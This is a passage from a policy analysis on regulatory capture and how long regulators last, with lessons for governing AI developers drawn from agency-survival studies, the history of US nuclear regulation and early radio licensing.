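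The barrier C can also grow if the people who benefit from the law become more numerous or better organized. If it grows at a rate h, the waiting time becomes ln(C/V0)/(g − h). With h at half of g, a tenfold higher barrier adds 6.6 years instead of 3.3. If h is at least as large as g, a barrier that starts above the stake stays above it indefinitely. Companies that profit from the law, such as auditors, can help by lobbying for it. But C could also shrink if legislators become afraid to upset developers the economy depends on.

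The model also treats the industry as a single actor. If five equal companies acted separately, each would count only its own fifth of the gain, and an attack would come 2.3 years later under annual doubling. Olson's theory suggests that five companies would probably manage to cooperate, unless they disagreed about the law itself.

Finally, C is the cost of the cheapest way to weaken the law. Making repeal ten times as expensive does not delay that weakening if the industry can get the agency's budget cut or influence its appointments for what repeal used to cost.

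### Industry influence on AI policy

The best early evidence on how AI companies influence US policy comes from *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, for which Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024. The interviewees were policy experts from government, academia and civil society, and none then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They most often named agenda-setting as an important channel of influence (15 interviews), followed by direct advocacy (13), influence over academics (10), control of information (9), the social and intellectual status of industry figures (7) and influence over the media (7).

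One form of agenda-setting was to warn that regulation would make the United States lose an AI race with China. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue about technical details, where officials can't match them.

Most of the experts did not believe that companies had already captured US policy. Most feared weak regulation or none, and only three interviews mentioned companies using regulation against competitors. The sample was small and not random, and the counts measure how often experts mentioned a channel, not how well it worked. No government was yet enforcing rules for general-purpose AI in the United States, Britain or the European Union, so the experts could say little about how companies might weaken a law after it passed.

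Newer research covers more events but uses a looser idea of capture. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues searched 100 news articles for 27 "capture mechanisms" and found 249 instances. The most common justification for industry-friendly policy, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15.

The totals depend heavily on which articles the team chose. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection, but in only 3% of the 75 from Reuters. The two people who labeled each article fully agreed on just 21 articles before discussing their disagreements. The list of mechanisms also includes hyping a product and disregarding existing laws, neither of which is capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs.

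*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, notes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to shut out rivals. It argues that a greater risk comes from groups whose work AI threatens, such as lawyers, teachers and health-care businesses, which could push a regulator to be too strict. Peltzman's model supports the point that developers won't be the only organized group. For now, though, the evidence suggests corrosive capture is the main danger from developers.

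### Could early action entrench a captured regulator?

*Law Proofing the Future* lists three conditions that make capture more likely: rapid innovation, companies that know more than their regulators, and resources concentrated in a few hands. All three already apply to AI, so companies might shape a regulator from the start. If the resulting law were weak, a high barrier to amendment would make it hard for reformers to strengthen. If the stake each side could organize doubled annually, but the reformers' was always a tenth of the industry's, reformers would need 3.3 years longer than the industry to overcome the same barrier.

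One answer is to make a law easier to strengthen than to weaken, as California's voters did by allowing only amendments that further their privacy law's purposes. Congress can't bind later Congresses this way, but it can put the burden of proof on developers, so that delay or deadlock keeps a model off the market. Such a rule could also protect established developers from new competitors, a common objection to licensing.

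Other safeguards aim to keep the agency independent. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical staff in government, non-industry funding for researchers, and stricter limits on officials who leave to work for companies they regulated. Those limits can also deter experts the agency needs from joining it. Fees on developers could pay for better staff, though the agency might then depend on the companies' money. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency about lobbying would be enough, and many saw no good targeted remedy for officials who come to share the industry's outlook.

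Moss and Carpenter review several ways to bring other points of view into an agency, including giving consumer advocates a formal role and assigning staff to challenge the agency's assumptions. Some economists favor splitting oversight between agencies, so that a company has to win over more than one. But AI expertise is scarce, and spreading it across agencies could leave each one more dependent on the industry. Courts can strike down decisions that lack evidence, but only after the agency has acted and only if someone entitled to sue does so. It is also hard to tell whether any of these safeguards work because, according to ProMarket, there is no agreed measure of capture and few people could apply one without bias.

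Press coverage can overcome the public's difficulty in organizing, at least for a while. Moss and Carpenter cite the 1980 US law on toxic waste sites, which Congress passed over the chemical industry's strong objections after national reporting on contamination at Love Canal, a neighborhood in New York State. Relying on this effect for AI would mean waiting for a visible disaster, and a developer that controls the evidence may be able to keep smaller warnings out of the news.

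## Statistical studies of how long agencies and laws last

Theories of capture imply that organized industries can gradually weaken their regulators, but they don't predict how often this happens. Since the 1970s, political scientists have compiled lists of agencies, programs, laws and presidential orders and recorded how long each lasted. Their studies give rough odds that a later government will abolish a regulator or revoke its powers.

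### How many agencies close

Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) compared the agencies inside US executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973. Of the 175 agencies in 1923, 148 still existed in 1973. But the comparison missed short-lived agencies that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973, because they appeared on neither list.

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) avoided this problem by following agencies from the year they opened. It covered 426 US agencies, excluding advisory bodies, that opened between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had closed. The article reports this as 62%, but its counts give 59%.

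Studies of how long agencies last measure risk with a hazard rate, the probability that an agency closes in a given year if it has survived until then. Suppose 100 agencies open together, and 10 close in the first year and 9 in the second. The hazard is 10% in both years, because only 90 agencies were left at the start of the second. Small differences in the hazard add up over time. At a constant hazard of 4% a year, 13 of the 100 agencies would remain after 50 years, compared with 36 at 2%.

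On average, about 3.8% of the agencies in Lewis's sample closed each year, compared with about 0.3% of Kaufman's 1923 group. Part of the gap is probably real, since Kaufman's agencies had already survived until 1923. The gap also comes partly from definitions, because Lewis counted an agency as closed if its name, location and functions all changed, even if much of its work continued elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, a new Surface Transportation Board took over its remaining work.

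Lewis also estimated that agencies Congress created by statute were about half as likely to close in a given year as those that presidents or department heads created on their own authority. The hazard of closure was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when the agency opened. It was about twice as high when one party controlled both Congress and the White House. By Lewis's calculation, it more than tripled when an agency that began under one party's full control came under the full control of the other.

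For AI, this creates a conflict between acting early and acting with broad support. A party that briefly held Congress and the presidency could create a regulator quickly, but the regulator would be in most danger once the other party held both. Votes from both parties probably reduce the danger, though Lewis did not test this.

### When the risk peaks

The economist Anthony Downs argued in the 1960s that agencies are most vulnerable when they are new, before they have built up supporters. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, reasoned that politicians rarely close an agency before learning something bad about it, and that they learn mostly from occasional scandals and disasters. Because closing an agency is also expensive and hard to reverse, they wait for more evidence. The risk of closure should therefore start low, peak, and then fall as the worst agencies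 disappear.

Carpenter and Lewis tested this on Lewis's data, excluding temporary agencies, which left 398 agencies and 227 closures. The risk of closure did start low and rise, but the timing of the peak depends on the method. A simple graph puts it at about five years, while Carpenter and Lewis prefer twelve in their conclusion. A few quiet years at the start are therefore weak evidence that an agency will last. In late 2026, no body that governments had created specifically for frontier AI was five years old. If AI keeps spreading quickly, such a body could reach the years when it is most likely to be closed just as the economy comes to depend on AI developers.

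Agencies were less likely to close when the government's budget deficit was large. Carpenter and Lewis explain that closing an agency costs money in the short run, because the government has to pay off staff and move programs elsewhere. The effect weakened when they accounted for how many new agencies opened each year. A government short of money might also cut an agency's budget instead of closing it, and their data would not show this. They left out agencies that budget cuts had made ineffective because they considered such cases rare and likely to end in closure anyway.

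### Designs that last longer

Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, used nearly the same agencies to ask whether limits on presidential control helped them survive. The model gave these chances of lasting 50 years, holding other features constant:

| Feature | Agencies with it | Agencies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt from normal White House budget review | almost 60% | 20% |
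| Has regulatory functions | 48% | 25% |
| Leaders serve fixed terms | 35% | 25% |

Limiting how many of an agency's leaders could come from one party more than doubled its chance of lasting 50 years, and creating it by statute added 20 to 30 percentage points. The figure for regulators implies that roughly 87% of them survive their first ten years. Opponents of an AI regulator would therefore probably fail to abolish it quickly, which gives them more reason to try to weaken it in other ways.

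Some of these results may not carry over to AI. The 39 agencies exempt from budget review include Amtrak, the passenger railroad, and the Congressional Budget Office, which have little in common with a body that licenses products. The result for fixed terms is statistically the weakest, and since *Trump v. Slaughter* a fixed term no longer protects most commissioners from dismissal. Lewis also found that, after accounting for the other features, agencies with a single head were about three times as likely as commissions to last 50 years.

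Lewis thinks insulated agencies last because their policies stay close to the middle of Congress, whose views change more slowly than those of successive presidents. Lewis had to assume that the policies stay there, because there was no good measure of agencies' policies. If the explanation is right, insulation would help an AI regulator survive under a president who sided with developers, but not once developers had won over Congress.

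The Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in 1972 to advise it on science and technology, was outside the president's control. After Republicans won Congress in 1994, they stopped funding it, partly because many of them thought it had strayed into areas such as health care. They never repealed the 1972 Act. A body that tested AI models and reported to Congress might be safe from a hostile president, but Congress could stop funding it in the same way.

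Insulated agencies may also have had more supporters from the start. Lewis controlled for the type of work each agency did and for divided government at its creation, but had no measure of the agency's support. The estimates therefore can't show how much longer a particular agency would last if Congress added one of these protections.

### Programs, laws and presidential orders

*After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) examined what happened to federal domestic programs created between 1971 and 2003. It separated programs that Congress ended from those it restructured, and tracked changes in funding. All of these changes were common. Programs did worse under a Congress whose partisan makeup differed substantially from that of the Congress that created them. The funding data could reveal programs that survived with deep cuts, which a count of closures would miss. But funding is a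 better guide to the condition of a spending program than to that of a regulator, which could have a growing budget and still approve everything.

A legislature can also rewrite a law without changing the agency or its budget. *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan, 2008) studied how long significant US laws kept their original terms. It argued that the chance of a later change depended partly on conditions at enactment, especially divided government and disagreement between the House and Senate. It also argued that complex laws were more likely to change, because legislators were less sure what the laws would do. The first AI laws fit that description. But the study covered amendments that strengthened laws as well as those that weakened them, and a long period without amendment may be a bad sign for a law about a fast-moving technology.

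*Executive action that lasts* (Lowande and Poznansky, 2024) found that presidents had never revoked about 75% of all executive orders, although orders look much more fragile than statutes because a new president can revoke one with a signature. The study extended to 2021 an earlier analysis, *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower, 2017), of how long orders lasted between 1937 and 2013. However, an order may survive only because nobody bothers to revoke it. In 1986 President Reagan revoked at once more than 360 old orders that the White House described as obsolete or inactive.

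Lowande and Poznansky found that a change of party in the White House made revocation more likely, but mainly for orders whose effects a new president could still change. Presidents were about 9 percentage points less likely to revoke orders that had immediate consequences for government property or staff, such as handing over land or releasing records. Revoking such an order does little to undo its effects. President Biden paused work on the wall along the Mexican border in 2021, for example, but the sections already built are still there.

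An order that made the government publish AI developers' safety reports would leave a permanent record. A duty to keep filing new reports is much easier to end, as President Trump showed when he revoked President Biden's AI order.

### What a count of survivors misses

How long an agency survives is a poor measure of how strict it is. The Civil Aeronautics Board shut out new airlines for decades, and a survival study would count those years as a success. It would count the board's abolition in 1985 as a failure, although most large airlines had opposed the deregulation that led to it. Four narcotics agencies count as closed in Lewis's data because the government replaced them with a stronger one, the Drug Enforcement Administration. Medicare's payment board would count as surviving for eight years, though it never had any members.

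These studies also don't directly test whether regulators weaken as an industry becomes indispensable. Lewis's models include wars, unemployment and party control, but not the size or lobbying of the industries that agencies regulated. Carpenter and Lewis wanted to add interest-group support, but noted that this might take more than 6,500 observations, one for every year of every agency's life. A direct test would have to record how large each industry was when its regulator began work, and how often the regulator then refused the industry's requests.

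American results may not hold in other countries either. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually repeal a statute far more easily than a US president can, so creating an agency by statute should protect it less there. But political turnover seems to matter in Britain too. Between 1989 and 2012, British ministers tended to close executive agencies that earlier ministers had created, and agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to close than others.

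Survival studies are especially bad at detecting what the political scientist Jacob Hacker calls policy drift, where a policy's effects change because circumstances change while its formal rules stay much the same. In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004), Hacker noted that the main US social programs had survived conservative attempts to cut them but covered a shrinking share of the risks families faced, as jobs became less secure and employers cut back health insurance and pensions. The federal minimum wage is a simpler example. It has been $7.25 an hour since July 2009, and by 2025 inflation had removed about a third of its buying power without Congress voting to lower it.

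Drift can be deliberate, because opponents who lack the votes to repeal a law may still have enough to block an update. Hacker expected drift where formal rules are hard to change and the officials who apply them have little discretion. Where officials have more discretion, opponents may instead redirect the policy from within, which Hacker calls conversion.

Entrenching the text of an AI law could therefore make drift more likely. Once a fixed training-compute threshold was out of date, a developer could escape the law just by stopping the legislature from lowering the threshold. In the lobbying model above, the cost C of weakening such a law could be very low even if repealing it would be very expensive.

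## Atomic energy: a regulator founded before its industry

A long history of one regulator can show whether it still refuses its industry anything, which a count of surviving agencies can't. The United States put atomic energy under a civilian commission in 1946, five years before any reactor generated electricity and eleven years before the country's first full-scale nuclear power plant opened. Few industries have had a regulator so early. Running a commercial reactor has required a federal license since 1954, though the agency that enforces this rule has changed a great deal.

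### From government monopoly to licensed industry

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 went much further than regulation. It made the government the sole owner of fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) and barred private companies from using atomic energy commercially. A new five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran the whole program, including weapons production.

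The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the field to private companies by letting them build and own reactors under license, although the government kept ownership of the fuel for another decade. Congress acted out of concern for international prestige rather than in response to an energy shortage. According to an official history, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), officials feared the United States would lose prestige if Britain or the Soviet Union developed civilian nuclear power first, and one commissioner warned of a "nuclear power race".

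The 1954 Act made the AEC responsible for making weapons, promoting commercial nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. Promotion usually took priority over protection. Utilities were reluctant to invest in an unproven technology, and the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC kept threatening to make the agency build reactors itself if companies were too slow. Commissioner Willard Libby worried in 1955 that unnecessary regulation would kill the technology before it could develop. The AEC was therefore under pressure to be lenient well before anyone depended on nuclear power. This would be hard to call capture under Carpenter and Moss's standard, because Congress had written the bias into the law without the industry having to bring it about.

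### Two licenses and the Fermi reactor

A company needed the AEC's approval twice, first to build a plant and then to operate it. The AEC could grant a construction permit if it had "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run at the proposed site without undue risk to the public. Once the plant was finished, the AEC checked that it met all safety requirements before licensing the company to load fuel and operate it. At each stage, the AEC's staff and a panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviewed the application separately, and the commissioners decided. The two-step process let companies start building while research on unsolved safety problems continued, but the owner had spent most of the money for the plant by the time the AEC made its second decision.

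In January 1956, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build the Fermi reactor, which led to the first serious dispute. The reactor was a fast breeder, a design that makes more fuel than it uses and which engineers understood less well than ordinary reactors. The site was within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The safeguards committee reported that there was too little information to be confident the reactor would be safe there. While the application was still under review, AEC chairman Lewis Strauss told Congress he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The AEC refused to give the committee's report to Michigan's governor, and in August it granted the permit by three votes to one, adding the word "conditional" to it.

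Labor unions sued, and an appeals court set the permit aside. In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union of Electrical Workers* (1961), the Supreme Court restored it 7–2. The majority held that the AEC could wait to make a definite safety finding until it decided on the operating license, since the company was building at its own risk. Justice William Douglas dissented, arguing that once millions of dollars had been invested, momentum would favor the applicant, and that no agency wants to be responsible for a white elephant. The AEC let the reactor start in 1963. Part of its fuel melted in 1966, without a serious release of radiation.

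Douglas's argument was the case for early authority applied to a single plant. In 1984 a licensing board did refuse an operating license for the nearly finished Byron plant in Illinois, the first such refusal, but an appeal board reopened the case and the plant was running the next year. A regulator that first sees an AI model after its developer has paid for the training run would face similar pressure to approve it.

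### What the industry needed from Congress

The Fermi permit angered Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the oversight committee. He wanted the law to guarantee the safeguards committee's existence, make its reports on license applications public, and require a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC opposed all three changes, but Anderson attached them to a bill that both the AEC and the industry badly wanted.

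That bill dealt with insurance. Private insurers would cover only $60 million of damage per reactor, far less than a severe accident might cost. General Electric said it would stop work on a plant it was building in Illinois unless the government provided more coverage. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government coverage and capped the industry's liability for an accident at the combined $560 million. Walker and Wellock describe the $500 million figure as rather arbitrary, since nobody could reliably estimate the damage. The AEC accepted Anderson's safety amendments to avoid delaying the insurance.

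This is some of the nuclear case's best evidence for acting early. Companies that could not proceed without government help were in no position to block stronger oversight. However, the industry's side of the bargain has lasted better than the public's. Congress set up the insurance scheme for ten years but has repeatedly renewed it, most recently in 2024, until 2065. It relaxed the hearing requirement as early as 1962, so that a hearing before the operating license was necessary only if someone asked for one.

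### The boom and the end of the AEC

Utilities ordered 4 reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50% while its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600%, so the work per employee more than quadrupled. The effect was much like that of a severe budget cut, though nobody had cut the agency's budget. By 1970 the average construction permit took over 18 months, up from about a year, and utilities complained bitterly about the delay.

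The AEC also moved money from safety research on ordinary reactors to breeder development. In tests in Idaho in late 1970 and early 1971, about 90% of the emergency cooling water escaped through the simulated break without reaching the core. The model core was only nine inches long, so the result did not show that cooling would fail in a real plant. But the AEC tried to keep the tests secret, even from its oversight committee in Congress, because it feared that they would slow licensing and endanger support for the breeder program.

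Even so, the AEC sometimes acted against the industry's wishes. In June 1971 it proposed design objectives that would cut permissible radioactive releases by a factor of about 100, over the industry's protests. This was partly a response to critics, including Minnesota, which in 1969 had limited one plant to about 3% of the releases the AEC allowed. Federal courts struck down Minnesota's limit because the 1954 Act left radiation safety to the federal government, so states could not set stricter limits than the AEC's.

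A court forced a bigger change the same summer. The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. The AEC chose to rely on other agencies' assessments and to consider environmental issues at hearings only if someone raised them. Environmentalists sued over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, and in July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's approach made "a mockery of the Act". James Schlesinger, the AEC's new chairman, decided not to appeal and told the industry to stop expecting the agency to fight its battles. Although the AEC's own statute had not changed, the agency became stricter because outsiders could enforce a newer law against it in court.

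Congress separated promotion from regulation in 1974. Its staff had considered this in 1956 but advised against it, mainly because they thought a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit experts. By the 1970s critics were comparing the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse, but the immediate push came from President Nixon, who wanted faster licensing after the Arab oil embargo. The Energy Reorganization Act gave safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and development to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. Congress took 20 years to correct this flaw in the 1954 Act, and the change passed partly because the industry hoped to benefit.

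### Inspections and the 1998 budget threat

The NRC was willing to use its powers. In March 1979 it ordered five reactors to shut down over an error in their earthquake calculations. About two weeks later, half the core of a reactor melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The NRC stopped issuing operating licenses until the following February, tightened operator training and decided to station at least two inspectors at every plant.

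By the 1990s the industry was complaining that inspections were arbitrary and too expensive, while whistleblowers at the Millstone plant in Connecticut accused the NRC of ignoring violations. *Time* put the whistleblowers on its cover in 1996. The NRC then required a formal vote of its commissioners before any of Millstone's three reactors, all of which had shut down, could restart. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici, who chaired the subcommittee that set the NRC's budget, threatened to cut that budget by about a third unless the agency changed its approach.

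The cut did not happen on that scale, but in 2000 the NRC adopted a new inspection system across the country. The system concentrates on the problems that pose the most risk and usually lets operators fix minor ones without a fine. The threat was probably not the only cause. Walker and Wellock trace the shift towards inspecting plants' actual performance to 1987, and in 1995 the commissioners had already endorsed using risk calculations to remove unnecessary burdens.

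A more worrying case followed at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In late 2001 the NRC's staff suspected cracks in the reactor's lid and drafted an order to shut the reactor down by the end of the year, but then let it run until February 2002. Workers soon found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressurized cooling water. The agency's inspector general concluded that the NRC had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner expense. The NRC had the legal power to shut the plant down and chose not to use it, even though the country could easily have done without the plant.

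### Rewriting the rules, 2024–2026

Political support for nuclear power grew in the 2020s because of climate change, rivalry with Russia and China, and rising demand for electricity. The ADVANCE Act of 2024, which passed the Senate by 88 votes to 2, required the NRC to license reactors more efficiently and to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. It also lowered some fees. The law kept the license requirement but restored some of the concern for the industry's growth that Congress had removed from the agency's mission in 1974.

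President Trump went further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, which gave the NRC 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor and required a "wholesale revision" of its rules. The next month he fired commissioner Christopher Hanson without giving a cause, although the 1974 Act allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. *Trump v. Slaughter* has since made such protections very hard to enforce.

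Murphy (2026), in *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, links the push for faster licensing to demand for power from electric vehicles, data centers and cryptocurrency mining. The administration wants to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, said the president's nuclear orders had compromised the NRC's independence, partly by requiring it to send rule changes to the White House for approval. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, denied this and said the agency would take longer than 18 months to review an application if safety required it.

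The order also set a deadline of November 2026 for the final rules, but Nieh told Murphy in September that the work would continue well into 2027. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, described one proposal, 553 pages long, as perhaps the most consequential change to reactor licensing in a generation. By early December the NRC had announced several final rules:

- Reactor developers can support a license application with test data from demonstration projects run by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) calls this the first major change to reactor rules completed under the order.
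- Contested hearings, which often used to take years, should mostly finish in about a year, and the simplest in about six months. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) notes that the standards for obtaining a license stay the same.
- The safeguards committee will concentrate on new designs and issues that are significant for safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

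In 1974 Congress separated the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion. The rule on test data partly reconnects them, because the Department of Energy promotes nuclear power. The executive order said the NRC should not revisit risks that the two departments had already addressed. The final rule is more cautious and still requires applicants to show how the earlier approval satisfies the commission's own requirements, and to account for any differences in design, site or hazards.

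Faster hearings can be as safe as slower ones, and the older process had plenty of waste. But under a deadline, a reviewer who is unsure about a design can no longer just keep asking questions, and must approve it, refuse it or explain to the White House why the decision is late.

### Did the design hold, or did the industry stay small?

Of the five routes of weakening, repeal has mattered least, since Congress has never seriously tried to abolish reactor licensing. The other four have all had some effect. Amendment relaxed the hearings in 1962 and changed the agency's mission in 2024. The threat of starving the agency of funds hastened the new inspection system, non-use nearly led to an accident at Davis-Besse, and displacement blocked Minnesota's stricter limits. The recent pressure on the NRC fits none of the five neatly, because the agency is rewriting its own rules on the president's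 orders.

The license requirement may partly explain why the regime has lasted, since companies that need a license have a reason to keep their regulator working. But the regime has also faced an easier test than an AI regulator might. Nuclear power has supplied about a fifth of US electricity since around 1990, and coal and gas plants could usually replace a reactor that had to close, so governments seldom had to choose between supporting the regulator and protecting the economy.

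France is a harder test, because reactors supplied more than 70% of its electricity in 2016. That October, as winter approached, its nuclear regulator ordered the state-controlled utility EDF to shut five reactors within three months to check for weak steel. Several others were already offline for similar checks, and electricity prices rose sharply. So dependence on an industry does not always stop a regulator from restricting it. But the regulator could close reactors a few at a time, which would be harder with an AI model that thousands of businesses used at once.

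Critics of nuclear regulation offer another explanation for the industry's size, which is that licensing kept it small. Executive Order 14300 points out that the government authorized 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies went on to complete, but that only two of those authorized since then have entered commercial operation. Walker and Wellock agree that by the late 1980s the complexity of licensing was a major deterrent. They compare two plants:

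| | Yankee Rowe | Seabrook |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for construction permit | 1956 | 1973 |
| Received operating license | 1960 | 1990 |
| Capacity (megawatts) | 175 | 1,150 |
| Construction cost | about $39 million | over $6 billion |

Seabrook cost about 23 times as much as Yankee Rowe per unit of capacity, or roughly five times as much after adjusting for inflation. Seabrook is an extreme case, though, because the governor of Massachusetts delayed it by refusing to help plan for evacuations.

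The timing also counts against blaming early licensing. The AEC was fairly lenient in the 1950s and 1960s, and the industry boomed under its rules. Regulation became much stricter in the 1970s, but demand for electricity slowed and interest rates rose in the same decade. Utilities eventually canceled more than 100 reactors, including all those ordered after 1973. New orders had stopped before the Three Mile Island accident. Eash-Gates and colleagues found in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020) that safety rules explained only part of the later rise in the cost of containment buildings, which are meant to hold in radiation after an accident.

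Regulation was probably one of several causes of the industry's stagnation. To the extent that it was, the regulator kept its leverage partly by limiting how much the country came to depend on reactors. Utilities burned more coal instead, and its pollution has killed many people. Supporters of early authority over AI can't take much comfort from a regime that lasted by holding back the technology, unless they think holding it back is worth the harm.

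The changes since 2024 fit the view that regulators lose authority when governments want more of what an industry sells. But demand for new reactors differs from dependence on existing ones, and concern about the climate has also encouraged these changes.

### What writers on AI governance take from the case

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of them concern arms races or international inspections, but a newer group looks at domestic safety regulation. The idea this group borrows most directly is "affirmative safety", which requires a developer to show that its risks are below a set threshold before it goes ahead. Other works in the group recommend a single outside oversight body with deep technical expertise, monitoring from development through to use, and compulsory reporting of accidents and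 near misses.

In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) draw on the Price-Anderson Act to suggest that a federal body could certify AI developers' safety practices, and that a cap on liability could encourage developers to adopt them voluntarily. They concede that capping a company's liability does not limit the harm. The precedent is weaker than it looks, because safety rules were mandatory for reactor owners, who needed a license whether or not they wanted the insurance.

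Hatz lists several differences that limit the analogy. AI is software, which is harder to track than uranium, and it develops much faster than reactors did. There is also no agreement about its dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) considered research reactors among other hazardous technologies but gave more attention to dangerous microbes, new chemicals and pesticides, which they considered closer to AI in how quickly and irreversibly harm can spread.

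The most important difference for timing is who controlled the technology first. In 1946 the US government owned the fuel, the reactors and most of the expertise, so companies had to ask it for access. Governments now have to ask AI developers, who already own their models and employ many of the leading experts. When General Electric threatened to leave the nuclear business, Congress could attach safety reforms to the Price-Anderson Act because the industry barely existed. Legislators would have much more to lose if a leading AI developer made the same threat today.

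## Broadcast licensing and the public-interest standard

The United States began licensing radio in 1912, several years before regular broadcasting existed. The first radio law did not let officials refuse a license, whereas the first atomic energy law gave the government almost total control. Congress replaced the radio law in 1927 with a much stronger one, under which a station could get or renew a license only if this served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". That standard is still in force, though regulators have rarely used it to take a station off the air. In 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) invoked the standard in an early review of ABC's television stations, which the agency ordered the day after President Trump objected to remarks by an ABC comedian.

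### The license that officials could not refuse

The Radio Act of 1912 made it a crime to transmit across state lines without a license from the Secretary of Commerce and Labor. The Federal Judicial Center notes that Congress passed it with telegraph signals in mind. The House committee that recommended the bill expected little more than a list of stations, similar to the government's register of merchant ships.

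Broadcasting then grew from almost nothing in 1920 to more than 500 stations by the end of 1922, and stations began to interfere with each other. Herbert Hoover, the commerce secretary, refused a new license to Intercity Radio, a wireless telegraph company in New York, because he could not find it a wavelength free of interference. In *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co. Inc* (Van Orsdel, 1923), a federal appeals court ruled that Hoover could choose the wavelength that would interfere least but had to issue the license.

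A second case removed most of the control Hoover had left. Zenith's station near Chicago had a license to broadcast only on Thursdays from 10 p.m. to midnight, and only when General Electric did not want the time for its Denver station. Zenith broadcast at other times and on a different wavelength. In April 1926 a federal judge ruled that this was not a crime, because Congress had not authorized Hoover to add his own restrictions. The judge also doubted that Congress could constitutionally grant such a power without a standard to guide its use. Hoover stopped assigning wavelengths and hours, and almost 200 new stations went on the air over the following months.

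The government had acted early, but this achieved little because it had no power to refuse licenses. Congress still passed a much stronger law within a year, even though the industry already had hundreds of stations, because interference was hurting broadcasters as well as listeners. An industry is easier to regulate late if it needs the regulator to solve one of its own problems.

### The 1927 Act

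Congress wrote the Radio Act of 1927 so that broadcasters could never own their frequencies. Broadcasting licenses could last at most three years. Applicants had to give up any claim based on earlier use of a frequency, and every license stated that it gave no rights beyond its term. A new Federal Radio Commission could revoke a license if the station broke the Act or the commission's rules. A station that let one candidate use its airtime had to offer the same opportunity to the others.

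The phrase "public interest, convenience, or necessity" came from public utility regulation. It provided the kind of standard that the Zenith judge had found missing, but Congress never defined it. Congress also banned the commission from censoring programs, without explaining how the commission could decide whether a station served the public while ignoring what it broadcast.

Most of the commission's powers were due to pass to the Secretary of Commerce after a year, but Congress kept extending the commission's authority and made it indefinite in 1929. The Communications Act of 1934 replaced the commission with the FCC. According to the trade magazine Broadcasting (1950), the new Act "substantially reenacted" the 1927 law.

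### Early enforcement

The commission's most important early decision was General Order 40, which moved most stations to new frequencies in November 1928. Congress had demanded an equal share of radio service for each of five regions. The commission set aside 40 channels that would each carry a single powerful station at night, and made the other stations share the rest. Well-equipped commercial stations got most of the best channels, while many college stations were limited to low power or daytime hours. The historian Robert McChesney counted 95 college stations in 1927 and fewer than half as many in 1930.

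The commission also refused to renew some licenses because of what the stations had broadcast. In 1930 it refused to renew the license of KFKB, a Kansas station whose owner, John Brinkley, read out listeners' letters about their illnesses and prescribed his own medicines on the air. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal, holding that the commission could consider a station's past conduct without censoring it. No rule had mentioned prescribing by radio, but the broad standard let the commission act against a danger that Congress had not foreseen. Brinkley soon began broadcasting from a more powerful station just across the Mexican border.

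The same flexibility was more troubling when it let the commission remove a critic of the government rather than a quack doctor. Robert Shuler, a Los Angeles minister, used the station of Trinity Methodist Church to attack Catholics, Jews and local officials he accused of corruption. The commission refused to renew the station's license in 1931, and the appeals court ruled the next year that the refusal did not violate the church's freedom of speech.

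Commercial stations could lose their frequencies too. In 1933 the U.S. Supreme Court let the commission take a frequency from two Chicago stations and give it to one in Indiana, a state with less than its share of stations.

### The defeat of the nonprofit stations in 1934

When Congress was writing the Communications Act, Senators Robert Wagner and Henry Hatfield proposed to cancel every broadcasting license and reserve a quarter of all radio facilities for nonprofit groups, such as schools, churches and unions. In the debate, Wagner complained that commercial stations had captured 98% of broadcasting without paying the government anything (Congressional Record, 1934).

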